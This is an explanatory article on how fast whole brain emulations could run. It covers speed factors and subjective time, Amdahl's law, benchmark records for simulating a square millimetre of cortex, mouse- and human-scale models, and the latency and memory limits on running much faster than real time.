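# Running brain emulations faster than real time: how fast they could go and what speed alone would buy

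## What does it mean to run an emulated brain faster than real time?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human brain. Such an emulation would be a program, so its speed would depend on the computer running it. On a fast enough computer, the emulated person could do a week of thinking in an hour. Much of the older writing calls brain emulation "uploading" and the emulated person an "upload".

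*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the usual method, which starts with scanning a brain. Scanning a living brain in enough detail looks very hard, so the paper mostly assumes that technicians would slice up a preserved one and image it at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. That should be fine enough to show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software then turns the images into a model by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, identifying its cell type, finding its synapses and estimating how they behave. Finally, a computer runs the model, updating the neurons moment by moment, together with a simulated body and surroundings for the brain to sense and act in.

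Modellers can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they have an inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes state. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows the language.

This approach rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that at some level of detail coarser than single atoms, the finer workings stop affecting what the brain does next. If no such level exists, they concede, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They list eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, most of the specialists guessed that an emulation would need a level between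 4 and 6, a range that runs from networks of spiking neurons to the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of each cell. The level needed affects speed, because each step down adds a great deal of arithmetic to every second of simulated brain activity.

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) and credit a 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle with the first careful analysis. Hanson's 1994 article considered what happens to wages and population once people can copy workers and run them at many times human speed. He later expanded his scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is his short word for an emulated human), which the blog Slate Star Codex discussed in *Book Review* (2016). All of this remains theory. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, judges that no brain model of any animal is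 yet fully biologically accurate. The human-scale model he describes, a rough one with wiring guided by an MRI scan, ran 120 times slower than real time.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces only a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal chain of causes that leads to them. In Liu and Writer's example, a laptop that emulates a handheld game console can play the console's games because it reproduces the console's own operations. Schons classes a language model trained on someone's letters as a simulation because, although it may produce sentences much like hers, nothing inside it works as her brain does.

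The roadmap also gives the distinction in symbols. Let a system have a state x, which changes step by step under a rule f, with inputs I and outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, whenever it gets the same inputs and starts from a matching state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

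The strict version is hard to apply to brains because they are probably chaotic. Tiny initial differences between the model and the original would grow until the two diverged, however carefully the model was built. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation then does something the original might well have done. It would be hard to ask for a closer match, since the original would not repeat itself exactly either.

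The symbol t in these formulas counts steps. The definition fixes which state follows which, and it puts no limit on how many seconds the computer spends on each step. The roadmap makes the same allowance in words: an emulation succeeds if it produces the same behaviour and results, "possibly with a speed difference". A machine that needed a year for one minute of a woman's thought and a machine that needed a millisecond could both be running perfectly good emulations of her. (Neuroscientists tend to call all their models simulations. The roadmap's second, looser usage fits that habit, since it keeps "emulation" for models with all the relevant properties of the brain and lets "simulation" cover models with only some of them.)

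### Speed factor and subjective time

The speed factor is the number of seconds of brain activity that the computer models per second of physical time. A factor of 1 is real time, higher factors are faster, and lower ones are slower. Neuroscientists often report the reciprocal, a slowdown, which is the physical time the computer takes to model one second of brain activity.

Subjective time is time as measured by the emulation's own clock. It equals physical time multiplied by the speed factor, so an emulation that runs for an hour at a speed factor of 1,000 goes through 1,000 subjective hours, or about six weeks. Subjective time measures how much brain activity has taken place. How long that activity felt is a separate and harder question.

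| Speed factor | One physical second holds | One physical day holds | One subjective year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 days | 36.5 days |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | about 2.7 years | about 8.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | about 11.6 days | about 2,700 years | about 32 seconds |

Writers often illustrate these speedups with a falling cup. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), in a passage quoted in Tomasik's *Sentience and clock speed* (2011), describes an upload running 1,000 times faster than real time that watches a coffee mug fall while finishing the newspaper and sending a few emails. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) raises the factor to 10,000 and describes a teacup falling towards the carpet over several hours. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the page. Several hours is too long for a one-metre fall,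 which takes about 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times real time.

Bostrom's other figures are more accurate. He writes that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than real time could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Four hours at 10,000 times are about four and a half years, and eight hours at a million times are a little over nine centuries. These unit conversions only show how much thinking time is available. The thesis would take an afternoon only if a doctoral student needed nothing that arrives at ordinary speed.

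The simplest way to go faster is a uniform speedup, in which every process in the emulated brain runs faster by the same factor and nothing else changes. A signal that takes five milliseconds to pass between two neurons in the original still takes five milliseconds on the emulation's clock. A skill that takes a month of practice still takes a subjective month. If the original needs eight hours of sleep, so does the emulation, but at a speedup of 1,000 those hours pass in about half a minute of real time. If only part of the brain were sped up, signals would reach their targets early or late relative to one another, and the emulation might no longer behave like the same person.

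Two runs of the same deterministic program pass through the same states if they receive the same inputs at the same steps, however long each run takes. So an emulated person in a simulated room would do what she would have done at real time, provided every part of her and the room were sped up by the same factor. Her experience would differ when she interacted with anything that wasn't sped up. If she watched a physical street through a camera, for example, she would see it in slow motion.

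A physical body is one of those things, and Hanson's 1994 article suggests shrinking it. A smaller limb can move back and forth more quickly, so he imagines a human-shaped upload about 7 millimetres tall, roughly 1/260 of ordinary height, whose brain runs about 260 times faster to keep up with its movements. He assumes that a brain needs 10^15 instructions per second at ordinary human speed and that it runs on molecular-scale mechanical computers, which nobody has built. On those assumptions, the upload would consume about 16 watts and glow in air like Tinkerbell. He thought other uploads would withdraw into virtual reality, or stay put and steer bodies remotely.

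### Going faster, making copies, thinking better

People often confuse three claims about a fast emulation: that it thinks a thousand times faster, that it is a thousand times smarter, and that running it is like having a thousand copies. Chapter 3 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* provides terms for distinguishing these claims, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarises.

A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that can be split into parts. Under Bostrom's definition, as given on the EA Forum, the group's overall performance must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, so ten copies of a good accountant would not qualify. A quality superintelligence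 is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, somewhat as humans differ from other animals.

*Superintelligence 5* uses the analogy of a baker, who can improve by making a cake faster, making more cakes, or making better cakes. The post also gives an example in which speed helps more than numbers. A person running at ten times ordinary speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search.

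Speeding up an emulation and copying it both use computing power. An owner with enough hardware for ten subjective years of brain activity per physical year could run one emulation at ten times real time or ten copies at real time. The total amount of thinking is the same, but the fast emulation ends the year with ten years of connected thought, while each copy has only one. The ten copies, however, can attend ten meetings at once. Hanson expected the most dramatic consequences to come from copying, and treated speed as one item in a longer list.

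A uniform speedup, by definition, does not improve the quality of thinking. A chess player who would blunder after ten minutes' thought still blunders after ten subjective minutes, which last 0.6 seconds at a speedup of 1,000. Speed can still help her if the rules give her ten physical minutes, since she then has almost seven subjective days to look for the mistake. Whether she finds it depends on how much human thinking improves with more time, which no definition can settle. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast enough mind might use its subjective centuries to design a better one, but speed would lead to better thinking this way only if the design work succeeded.

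### Amdahl's law

Very few jobs consist purely of thought. Computer engineers met the same problem when they sped up one part of a calculation and found that the whole hardly improved, and the rule they use for it carries the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Let p be the share of a job's original duration that goes into the part one can accelerate, and s the factor by which one accelerates it. The job as a whole then speeds up by

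S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

As s grows, the term p/s shrinks towards nothing and S approaches 1/(1 − p). No value of s gets past that ceiling.

Suppose the baker's cake takes 20 minutes to mix and 40 minutes to bake. Only the mixing depends on her speed, so p is one third. If she works ten times faster, the mixing takes 2 minutes and the whole cake takes 42 minutes instead of 60, a gain of about 1.43. If she works a thousand times faster, the mixing takes 1.2 seconds and the gain is just under 1.5. The gain can't exceed 1.5 however fast she works, because the cake still has to bake for 40 minutes.

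Work that is mostly mental speeds up more, though less than one might guess. If thinking takes up 99 per cent of a project, a speed factor of 1,000 finishes it about 91 times sooner, and a factor of a million only about 100 times sooner. By the same formula, a project gets even a 500-fold speedup from a factor of 1,000 only if the parts that do not speed up, such as phone calls, take no more than 1/999 of the original time, or about 29 seconds in an eight-hour day.

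The law's main weakness as a guide to what a fast person would do is that it assumes the job is fixed. She could rearrange the work, do something else while waiting, or choose projects that involve less waiting. Hanson made the law's point informally in 1994. The first uploads would work mostly with ordinary humans and manage physical processes tuned to human speed, so he doubted that running very much faster would be worth the cost of the hardware. He expected that to change as uploads became a larger part of the economy and whole communities of them settled on a common faster speed.

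## How fast do brain simulations run today?

The fastest simulation of cortex at its natural wiring density ran 22.7 times faster than real time, for a patch of one square millimetre. Simulations of a whole mouse cortex run slower than real time, and the human-scale model that Schons describes ran 120 times slower than real time. The wiring in all of these models is averaged or partly random, so none emulates a particular brain. They are still the best evidence available on how quickly a computer can simulate a second of brain activity.

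### A square millimetre of cortex

Most of the careful speed measurements use a single model, which Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann proposed in 2014. It represents the tissue beneath one square millimetre of the surface of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. The neurons sit in four layers, each containing excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to fire. Experiments on rats and cats provided the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a neuron of another, and the program picks the pairs at random using those probabilities.

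Earlier models of local circuits were scaled down, and nobody could be sure how that changed their activity. Potjans and Diesmann gave each neuron its natural number of synapses, about 3,900 on average. The model therefore needed a lot of computation, and at first simulating one second of activity took several minutes. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how this difficulty led to a competition. Teams with very different computers all tried to run the same circuit, so their results are fairly directly comparable.

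The neurons themselves are very simple. Modellers call them "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, and the main thing the computer tracks for each is the voltage V across its membrane:

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R I

The voltage V leaks back towards a resting value E over a time of about τ, while incoming current I pushes it up or down (R converts current into voltage). When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse, and V drops back. After a short delay the spike reaches the neuron's synapses, and each synapse changes the current into the neuron on its other side by an amount called the synapse's weight.

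The computer updates the whole circuit in time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. Neurons fire 3.2 times a second on average, so only about 25 of the 77,169 neurons fire in any one step, but the computer has to deliver their spikes to nearly 100,000 synapses. It spends most of its time finding the right synapses in memory and moving spikes between processors, rather than updating voltages.

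### The record from 2018 to 2026

Senk and colleagues collected the results up to 2023. The latest is from Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. The table shows some of these results converted to speed factors.

| Year | Machine | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, built for spiking networks | 0.05 |
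| 2018 | 12 ordinary server nodes | 0.41 |
| 2018 | One graphics processor (Tesla V100) | 0.54 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker with better software | 1 |
| 2022 | Two ordinary server nodes | 1.9 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, using 345 reconfigurable chips | 4 |
| 2023 | One graphics processor (RTX 4090) | 3.7 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, using 35 reconfigurable chips | 20 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore processors | 22.7 |

SpiNNaker is a machine made of many small, low-power processors. It was designed for time steps of 1 millisecond, but the Potjans-Diesmann model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds to behave correctly, and in 2018 the machine ran it 20 times slower than real time. A year later, it ran the model in real time on the same chips, after programmers spread the handling of spikes over more processors and changed the starting voltages, which had been making too many neurons fire in the first step. The machine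 kept pace for 12 hours, finishing every 0.1-millisecond step in 0.1 milliseconds.

The jump to 20 times real time came from neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Its designers built dedicated circuits for updating the neurons and for fetching synapse data straight from memory. They also linked distant boards directly, so spikes cross the machine in fewer hops. Senk and colleagues point out that ordinary server software would spend longer just passing messages between nodes than neuroAIx takes for its entire run. The drawback is that a new type of neuron or network often means generating the circuit design again.

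Schöfmann and colleagues reached a slightly higher speed, 22.7 times real time, on commercial processors that Graphcore designed for machine learning. Each core, or small computing unit, has a private memory of 624 kilobytes. Four of the processors have 5,888 cores in total, so each core simulates about 13 neurons. The team grouped the cores so that each one stores only the synapses from one group of sending neurons to one group of receiving neurons, and has to check only the spikes from those senders. At that speed, a time step takes about 4.4 microseconds, and a day of the circuit's activity takes about an hour to simulate. Changing the neuron model takes only seconds of recompiling.

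The same team also tried eight processors, and the speed factor fell to at most 15.6. The obstacle is latency, the time that even a tiny message takes to arrive. Even on four processors, each of the 35,328 parallel threads handled an average of only 2.7 synapses per step, so dividing the work further saved very little time, while the spikes had further to travel. Four was also the smallest number of processors that could hold the model in memory, so the fastest arrangement was the smallest one that worked. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to speed up a fixed piece of brain by buying more hardware.

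Neuroscientists want faster simulations because learning in the brain takes hours or days. They often need the result of one simulation before they can design the next, so running many at once doesn't help much. The field's target is 100 times real time. Senk and colleagues extrapolate from how speed has improved as chip features have shrunk. They think even 10 times real time would be hard to reach on ordinary and graphics processors without much better algorithms, but that 100 times is plausible for dedicated designs like neuroAIx. The Graphcore result suggests that the distinction between the two kinds of hardware is less sharp than it seemed, since a programmable commercial chip now holds the record. That chip would still need to be more than four times faster to reach the target.

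### How accurate the fast simulations are

Because the circuit's activity is so irregular, teams compare a simulation's statistics with those of a reference simulation rather than trying to match it spike for spike. Senk and colleagues recommend simulating 15 minutes of brain time and checking three distributions: how often individual neurons fire, how irregular the gaps between their spikes are, and how strongly the firing of different neurons is correlated. Schöfmann and colleagues compared their simulation with NEST, a widely used simulator for ordinary processors, in this way and found that the distributions matched.

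These tests can detect when a machine's arithmetic or timing is too imprecise, but they are much weaker as a test of whether every synapse is right. Senk and colleagues report that when one team replaced all the individual weights with the average for their type of connection, the correlation measures stayed the same. A mathematical theory of average activity, which does not simulate single neurons, can also reproduce the main statistics. This weakness hardly matters to a neuroscientist studying typical cortex, but it would matter a great deal for an emulation. A person's memories presumably depend on the strengths of particular synapses, and a simulator could scramble those strengths and still pass all three tests.

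The model also leaves out a lot of biology. Its neurons have no branches, and its synapses never change, so the circuit cannot learn. Senk and colleagues warn that adding learning would make simulations slower than the benchmark results suggest. They say even the best current software cannot handle learning in circuits larger than this one. Schöfmann and colleagues think their approach would suit networks that learn, but they have not yet run one.

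Some of the omissions are minor. The timed runs on the Graphcore processors excluded the roughly two minutes needed to set up the circuit, which would be trivial for an emulation that ran for months. The team also switched off the recording of spikes. The circuit received a steady background current in place of the irregular input that real cortex gets from the rest of the brain, but Potjans and Diesmann had found that this substitution makes little difference to the statistics.

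### Analogue hardware

All the machines in the table calculate what a neuron would do. BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University, instead uses electronic circuits that behave like neurons, so there are no time steps to compute. The voltage in each circuit rises, leaks away and triggers a pulse according to roughly the same equation as a neuron's membrane, but the circuit runs faster because electronic components can charge and discharge far more quickly than a cell can. The first generation runs 10,000 times faster than biology and the second 1,000 times faster.

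Both speed factors are far higher than any in the table, but the hardware limits the size of the network. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapses each, or 131,072 synapses in all. A neuron in the Potjans-Diesmann model has about 15 times as many synapses as one circuit can take. Engineers can combine several circuits into one neuron, but at 16 circuits per neuron, only 32 neurons would fit on a chip. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full model would need more than 2,000 chips.

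The older BrainScaleS-1 is larger, occupying a whole silicon wafer with 196,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses. That is enough neurons for a square millimetre of cortex but only about a seventh of the synapses, so the team that put the Potjans-Diesmann model on the wafer had to shrink the model. They also had to use a different kind of synapse, because the wafer's circuits could not reproduce the originals. Senk and colleagues therefore leave the result out of their comparison.

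Analogue chips are also less flexible than digital machines. A programmer who wants a more realistic neuron on a digital machine can write a new equation and accept a slower run. On an analogue chip the equation is part of the hardware, so the chip's designers have to decide in advance which features of a neuron matter. That decision would be premature for brain emulation, because specialists still disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. BrainScaleS shows that electronics can run neuron-like dynamics thousands of times faster than cells do, but nobody has yet shown that such circuits could keep that speed while exchanging spikes across a system the size of a brain.

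### Mouse-sized and human-sized models

Larger models are slower, even when they use the same simple neurons. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated 32 visual areas of a macaque monkey's cortex. The model represents each area as a square-millimetre patch much like the Potjans-Diesmann circuit, and has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses in total. It ran about 15 times slower than real time with one graphics processor per area.

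The processors were V100s, the type that ran a single patch at a little over half of real-time speed in 2018. The full simulation therefore ran slower than a single patch, even though every patch had its own processor. This is partly because each processor had to store about two and a half times as many synapses, many of them carrying spikes from other areas. The comparison is rough because the software and the level of activity also differed.

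The most detailed simulation of comparable size is a model of the whole mouse cortex that Rin Kuriyama, Anton Arkhipov, Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues ran in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) gives its size as almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. Each neuron is modeled as a branching tree of many compartments, each with its own voltage and ion flows. A blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), reports that one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute. The run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, so each node simulated only about 60 neurons. The Allen Institute's published recording shows the cortex at rest. The model covers only the cortex, and the simulation included no body or task.

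The simplifications become severe at human scale. In the newest example, *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the numbers in a human brain, on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The neurons are simple leaky integrate-and-fire models, and the synapses do not learn. The team estimated from MRI scans how many neurons to put in each small block of the brain and how strongly the blocks connect, then drew individual synapses from probability distributions. The main stage of computing took a little under 50 minutes, but the team does not report how much brain time it covered, so the speed factor cannot be calculated.

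There is also much less evidence that CerebroSim behaves like a brain than there is for the square-millimetre model. Feng and colleagues show how 5,638 neurons fire under normal and epileptic conditions and describe the differences. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and the signals brain scanners record.

The best available figure for speed at human scale is the 120-fold slowdown that Schons gives. JUPITER, a new European supercomputer, might eventually provide another. Golosio and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating memory use from smaller runs, that it could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. The largest network they simulated had 230 million randomly connected neurons and ran on 1,024 graphics processors.

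### How much has changed since 2008

Most of the brain simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed in their 2008 roadmap ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology. Large models stayed in that range for some years. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a 2012 simulation of 20 million neurons that needed nearly 240 seconds to simulate one second of brain time. It also lists a model of a cat's visual cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons, that ran about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second in its neurons' average firing rate.

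Slowdowns of 15 and 32 for millions of neurons are clearly better than that, but the improvement is small compared with the growth in computing power over the same period. Researchers have used much of the added power to run bigger and more detailed models, which is reasonable for neuroscience. A team whose main aim was speed could therefore probably run a smaller brain faster than the largest simulations run.

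How much extra hardware speeds up a simulation depends on how much work each processor already has. When Feng and colleagues ran their whole-brain model on four times as many nodes, it ran nearly four times faster, achieving 94 per cent of the ideal gain. A half-sized brain also scaled well at first, but its efficiency fell from 93 to 71 per cent when they spread it over the full 18,432 nodes, because the computing no longer took long enough to cover the time spent on messages. The square-millimetre circuit on eight Graphcore processors is an extreme case of the same problem. A human-scale model is so large that adding machines still makes it faster, at least up to the size of today's biggest supercomputers.

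### Memory, communication and data

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 names memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which a machine's parts can exchange data) as the main hardware bottlenecks. The results above support this. Schöfmann and colleagues need 7 bytes to store a synapse, so 100 trillion synapses would take at least 700 terabytes. A human brain would need about 1.3 million Graphcore processors if its synapses were packed as tightly as those in the team's square-millimetre model. Even the team's next-larger benchmark models, with at least ten times as many neurons, are hard to fit into the memory of such processors.

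Arithmetic speed has little to do with how fast the simulation runs on LineShine. According to Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*, the machine leads the world ranking with 2.198 exaflops, or about two billion billion operations per second. CerebroSim sustained about 1 per cent of that. Spikes make poor use of a supercomputer's network, because the average message in the simulation was only 357 bytes long and the links work best with several thousand. Feng and colleagues bundled messages that were going the same way. They also used the natural delays between neurons to send spikes that were not due for several time steps early, while the processors were busy with other work. Their program ran between 59 and 262 per cent faster than a version with standard communication software.

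CerebroSim's solution to the memory problem is less useful for emulation. Instead of storing synapses, it regenerates them from a random seed whenever a neuron fires. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22 per cent of the original. Regeneration works only because the synapses are drawn at random and never change. An emulated person's synapses would not be random and would change as she learned, so the computer would have to store and update every one. Hardware that can simulate a random network the size of a human brain may therefore be unable to emulate a person.

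According to the report, data is a bigger obstacle than any of this. Feng and colleagues left learning out of their model because biologists do not know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. Real wiring diagrams exist only for much smaller brains. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a fruit fly brain model with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, whose connections come from a map of an actual fly brain. It has a sixth as many synapses as the Potjans-Diesmann circuit, so today's hardware could probably run it faster than real time. The model still uses simple leaky neurons, because a wiring map shows which cells connect, but much of how they behave must be measured or guessed.

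## How fast could a single emulated brain run?

Hanson estimates that an emulation could run at least a million times faster than real time if energy and cooling were cheap enough. Today's best computer networks would limit it to about 200 times real time, given the 0.1-millisecond time step that simulators commonly use. Much of the difference comes from communication, because emulated neurons need one another's signals, and a faster emulation leaves those signals less time to cross the machine.

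### Why processors have to wait for one another

Schöfmann and colleagues divide each cycle of a typical simulation into four phases. In the "update" phase, each processor advances its neurons by a short stretch of brain time and records which of them fire. In "collocate", it packs those spikes into a compact list. In "communicate", the processors send each other their lists. In "deliver", each processor looks up which of its neurons an incoming spike affects and adds the synapse's weight to their input, in a slot for the time when the spike should arrive.

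The simulator needs these slots because a spike takes time to travel. Suppose a neuron fires and its signal takes 1 millisecond to reach a second neuron on another processor. The second processor can calculate that millisecond without receiving the spike, because the spike can't have affected its neuron yet. The processors can therefore work alone for as long as the shortest delay between any two neurons, called the minimum synaptic delay. If one continued for longer, it might calculate a neuron's voltage without a spike that should already have changed it.

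This puts a simple ceiling on speed. If the minimum delay is d and one exchange of spikes takes a physical time L, the speed factor s cannot exceed

s = d / L

even if all the other work took no time at all. With a minimum delay of 0.1 milliseconds and an exchange that takes 1 microsecond, the ceiling is 100 times real time. If the shortest delay were 1 millisecond, the processors could take ten steps between exchanges and the ceiling would be 1,000.

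Under this scheme, a few connections with short delays can slow down the whole machine. Feng and colleagues report that delays in their CerebroSim model of the human brain average about 76 time steps, but the shortest is a single step. Some neurons are also connected by gap junctions, electrical contacts with practically no delay. Sandberg and Bostrom describe these as relatively rare in mammals, so a programmer could probably keep the cells that share them on one processor.

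### The time available for each step

The table shows how much real time a 0.1-millisecond simulation step can take at different emulation speeds. The last column shows how far a signal travels in that time at half the speed of light, the speed Hanson gives for signals in today's circuit boards in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*.

| Speed factor | Physical time per step | Distance a signal covers |
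|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 15 km |
| 22.7 (current record for the square-millimetre circuit) | 4.4 microseconds | 660 m |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 150 m |
| 1,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 15 m |
| 10,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 1.5 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 1.5 cm |

Senk and colleagues compare the 1-microsecond budget with InfiniBand, a type of network that links the computers in many supercomputers. A message takes about 5 microseconds to cross an older InfiniBand network and about 0.5 microseconds to cross a modern one. If the processors exchange spikes at every step, the older network limits them to 20 times real time and the newer one to 200, even if calculation took no time. Messages in a large machine may also have to pass through several switches. On LineShine, the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim, a single hop takes 1.07 microseconds, which alone would cap such a simulation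 at about 93 times real time.

A single graphics processor avoids network delays, but launching each new piece of work on it takes at least 2.5 microseconds, according to a measurement that Senk and colleagues cite. The simulator GeNN launches four pieces of work per step when it runs the Potjans-Diesmann circuit, which takes at least 10 microseconds in total. GeNN therefore could not go much beyond 10 times real time even if the graphics processor did its calculations instantly.

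Even memory inside a chip is slow on this scale. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives figures for the A100, a graphics processor whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. A read from its nearest cache, a small store of fast memory, takes about 30 ticks, or 21 nanoseconds. A read from the next cache takes 200 to 350 ticks, or about 140 to 250 nanoseconds. At 1,000 times real time, a step would last 100 nanoseconds, enough for four reads from the nearest cache, one after another, but less than one from the next. At a million times, a step would last 0.1 nanoseconds, which is shorter than one tick, so no processor with this clock could run that fast. Even if it completed a whole step on every tick, it would reach only 141,000 times real time.

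### Ten thousand cycles per firing

One of Hanson's two estimates of the maximum speed in *Scales* starts from how long a neuron takes to fire. He writes that real neurons usually need at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuit he cites can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. He supposes that a parallel program could compute one firing in 10,000 cycles of such a circuit, or 15 nanoseconds, which would be about 1.3 million times faster than the neuron. Since quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles, he concludes that speedups of at least a million seem feasible, provided that energy and cooling are cheap enough for anyone to use such fast circuits.

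The estimate treats a firing as a single computation, but a time-stepped simulation needs 200, because 20 milliseconds contain 200 steps of 0.1 milliseconds and new input can arrive during any of them. If every step took Hanson's 15 nanoseconds, the emulation would run only about 6,700 times faster than real time. To run a million times faster on the same circuits, it would have to finish both the calculation and the exchange of spikes for each step within 67 cycles.

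For the simplest neuron models, 67 cycles might be enough for the calculation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich of the arithmetic needed to simulate a millisecond of a neuron's activity. An integrate-and-fire model takes 5 operations, and Izhikevich's own model, which can reproduce a much wider range of behaviour, takes 13. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1,200, in ten steps of 120 each. These figures leave out synapses and the neuron's branches. Sandberg and Bostrom roughly estimate that a model with many separate compartments needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much arithmetic, though a parallel machine could work on many compartments at once.

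The cycle time is optimistic too. One arithmetic operation requires a long series of switching events, so practical processors have much longer cycles than Hanson's fastest circuit. An A100's clock is about 470 times slower. If each step took 10,000 ticks of that clock, the emulation would run at 14 times real time, which is in the range reached by the fastest simulations of the square-millimetre circuit. Hanson was asking what future hardware might do, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows how much his figure of a million depends on both the exotic circuit and the single 20-millisecond job.

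### Ways around the time step

Hanson could reply that the 0.1-millisecond step is only a convenience for programmers, since the brain has no clock that ticks at that interval. Sandberg and Bostrom think it conservative to assume that an emulation needs a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds to capture spike timing. If each step covered 1 millisecond of brain activity and took 15 nanoseconds to compute, the emulation would run at about 67,000 times real time.

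But the step might also have to be shorter. Ion channels, the pores that let charge through a neuron's membrane, open in about 0.1 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation that modelled individual channels and enzymes would need 10 to 1,000 times more detail than that. If so, 15 nanoseconds per step would give somewhere between 670 and 7 times real time. The level of biological detail that an emulation needs, which nobody knows, can therefore change the answer by a factor of 10,000. (Finer steps inside a neuron wouldn't force processors to exchange spikes more often, since the synaptic delays would stay the same.)

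An event-driven simulation has no fixed step. The program keeps a queue of spikes that are on their way and jumps straight to the next arrival. This works for simple neurons because a formula gives their voltage at any moment between arrivals. The roadmap compares the costs of the two methods per second of brain time. In slightly simplified form, they are

time-driven: c₁N/Δt + c₂FNp

event-driven: c₃FNp

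where N is the number of neurons, F how often each one fires per second, p the number of synapses per neuron and Δt the time step. The constants are the costs of updating a neuron once (c₁), passing on one spike (c₂), and handling one arrival in the event-driven program, including the work of managing the queue (c₃).

Event-driven simulation doesn't necessarily take much less computation than simulation with fixed time steps, because although neurons fire rarely, each has thousands of inputs. In the roadmap's example, neurons fire once a second and have 10,000 synapses each, so every neuron receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. An event-driven program therefore has to update each neuron as often as a program with 0.1-millisecond steps would. In the Potjans-Diesmann circuit, the average gap between arriving spikes is even shorter, at 0.08 milliseconds.

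Processing events in the right order is also hard on a parallel machine. A processor can't safely handle a spike while an earlier one might still be on its way from elsewhere, so it ends up waiting for the other processors anyway. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, let the processors run ahead and correct their mistakes afterwards. Their program keeps the 0.1-millisecond step, but the processors stop to synchronise only once every 20 steps. In between, each processor works with the spikes it has received and saves the recent states of its neurons. When a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to the step at which the spike was due and recalculates from there. It then sends any spike that the neuron should have fired, and an "anti-spike" to cancel any that was sent by mistake.

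On a model of the marmoset cortex with 9.7 million neurons, this made the simulation up to 1.4 times faster than the program it was based on. Synchronising less often than every 20 steps didn't help, because the number of corrections rose too much. Running ahead works well only if late spikes rarely matter, which becomes less likely as the emulation speeds up, because more steps go by while each message is in transit.

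Hardware can also run without a time step. *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (2026) describes a chip with no clock, in which spikes pass through chains of simple circuits that each delay them by about half a nanosecond. The shortest connections have an average delay of 11.2 nanoseconds. If that represented a biological delay of 1 millisecond, the chip would run about 90,000 times faster than real time, and shorter chains would make it faster. The chip's synaptic weights are either 1 or 2 and, like the delays, are part of the wiring. That seems a poor fit for a brain, whose synapses have many different strengths and keep changing.

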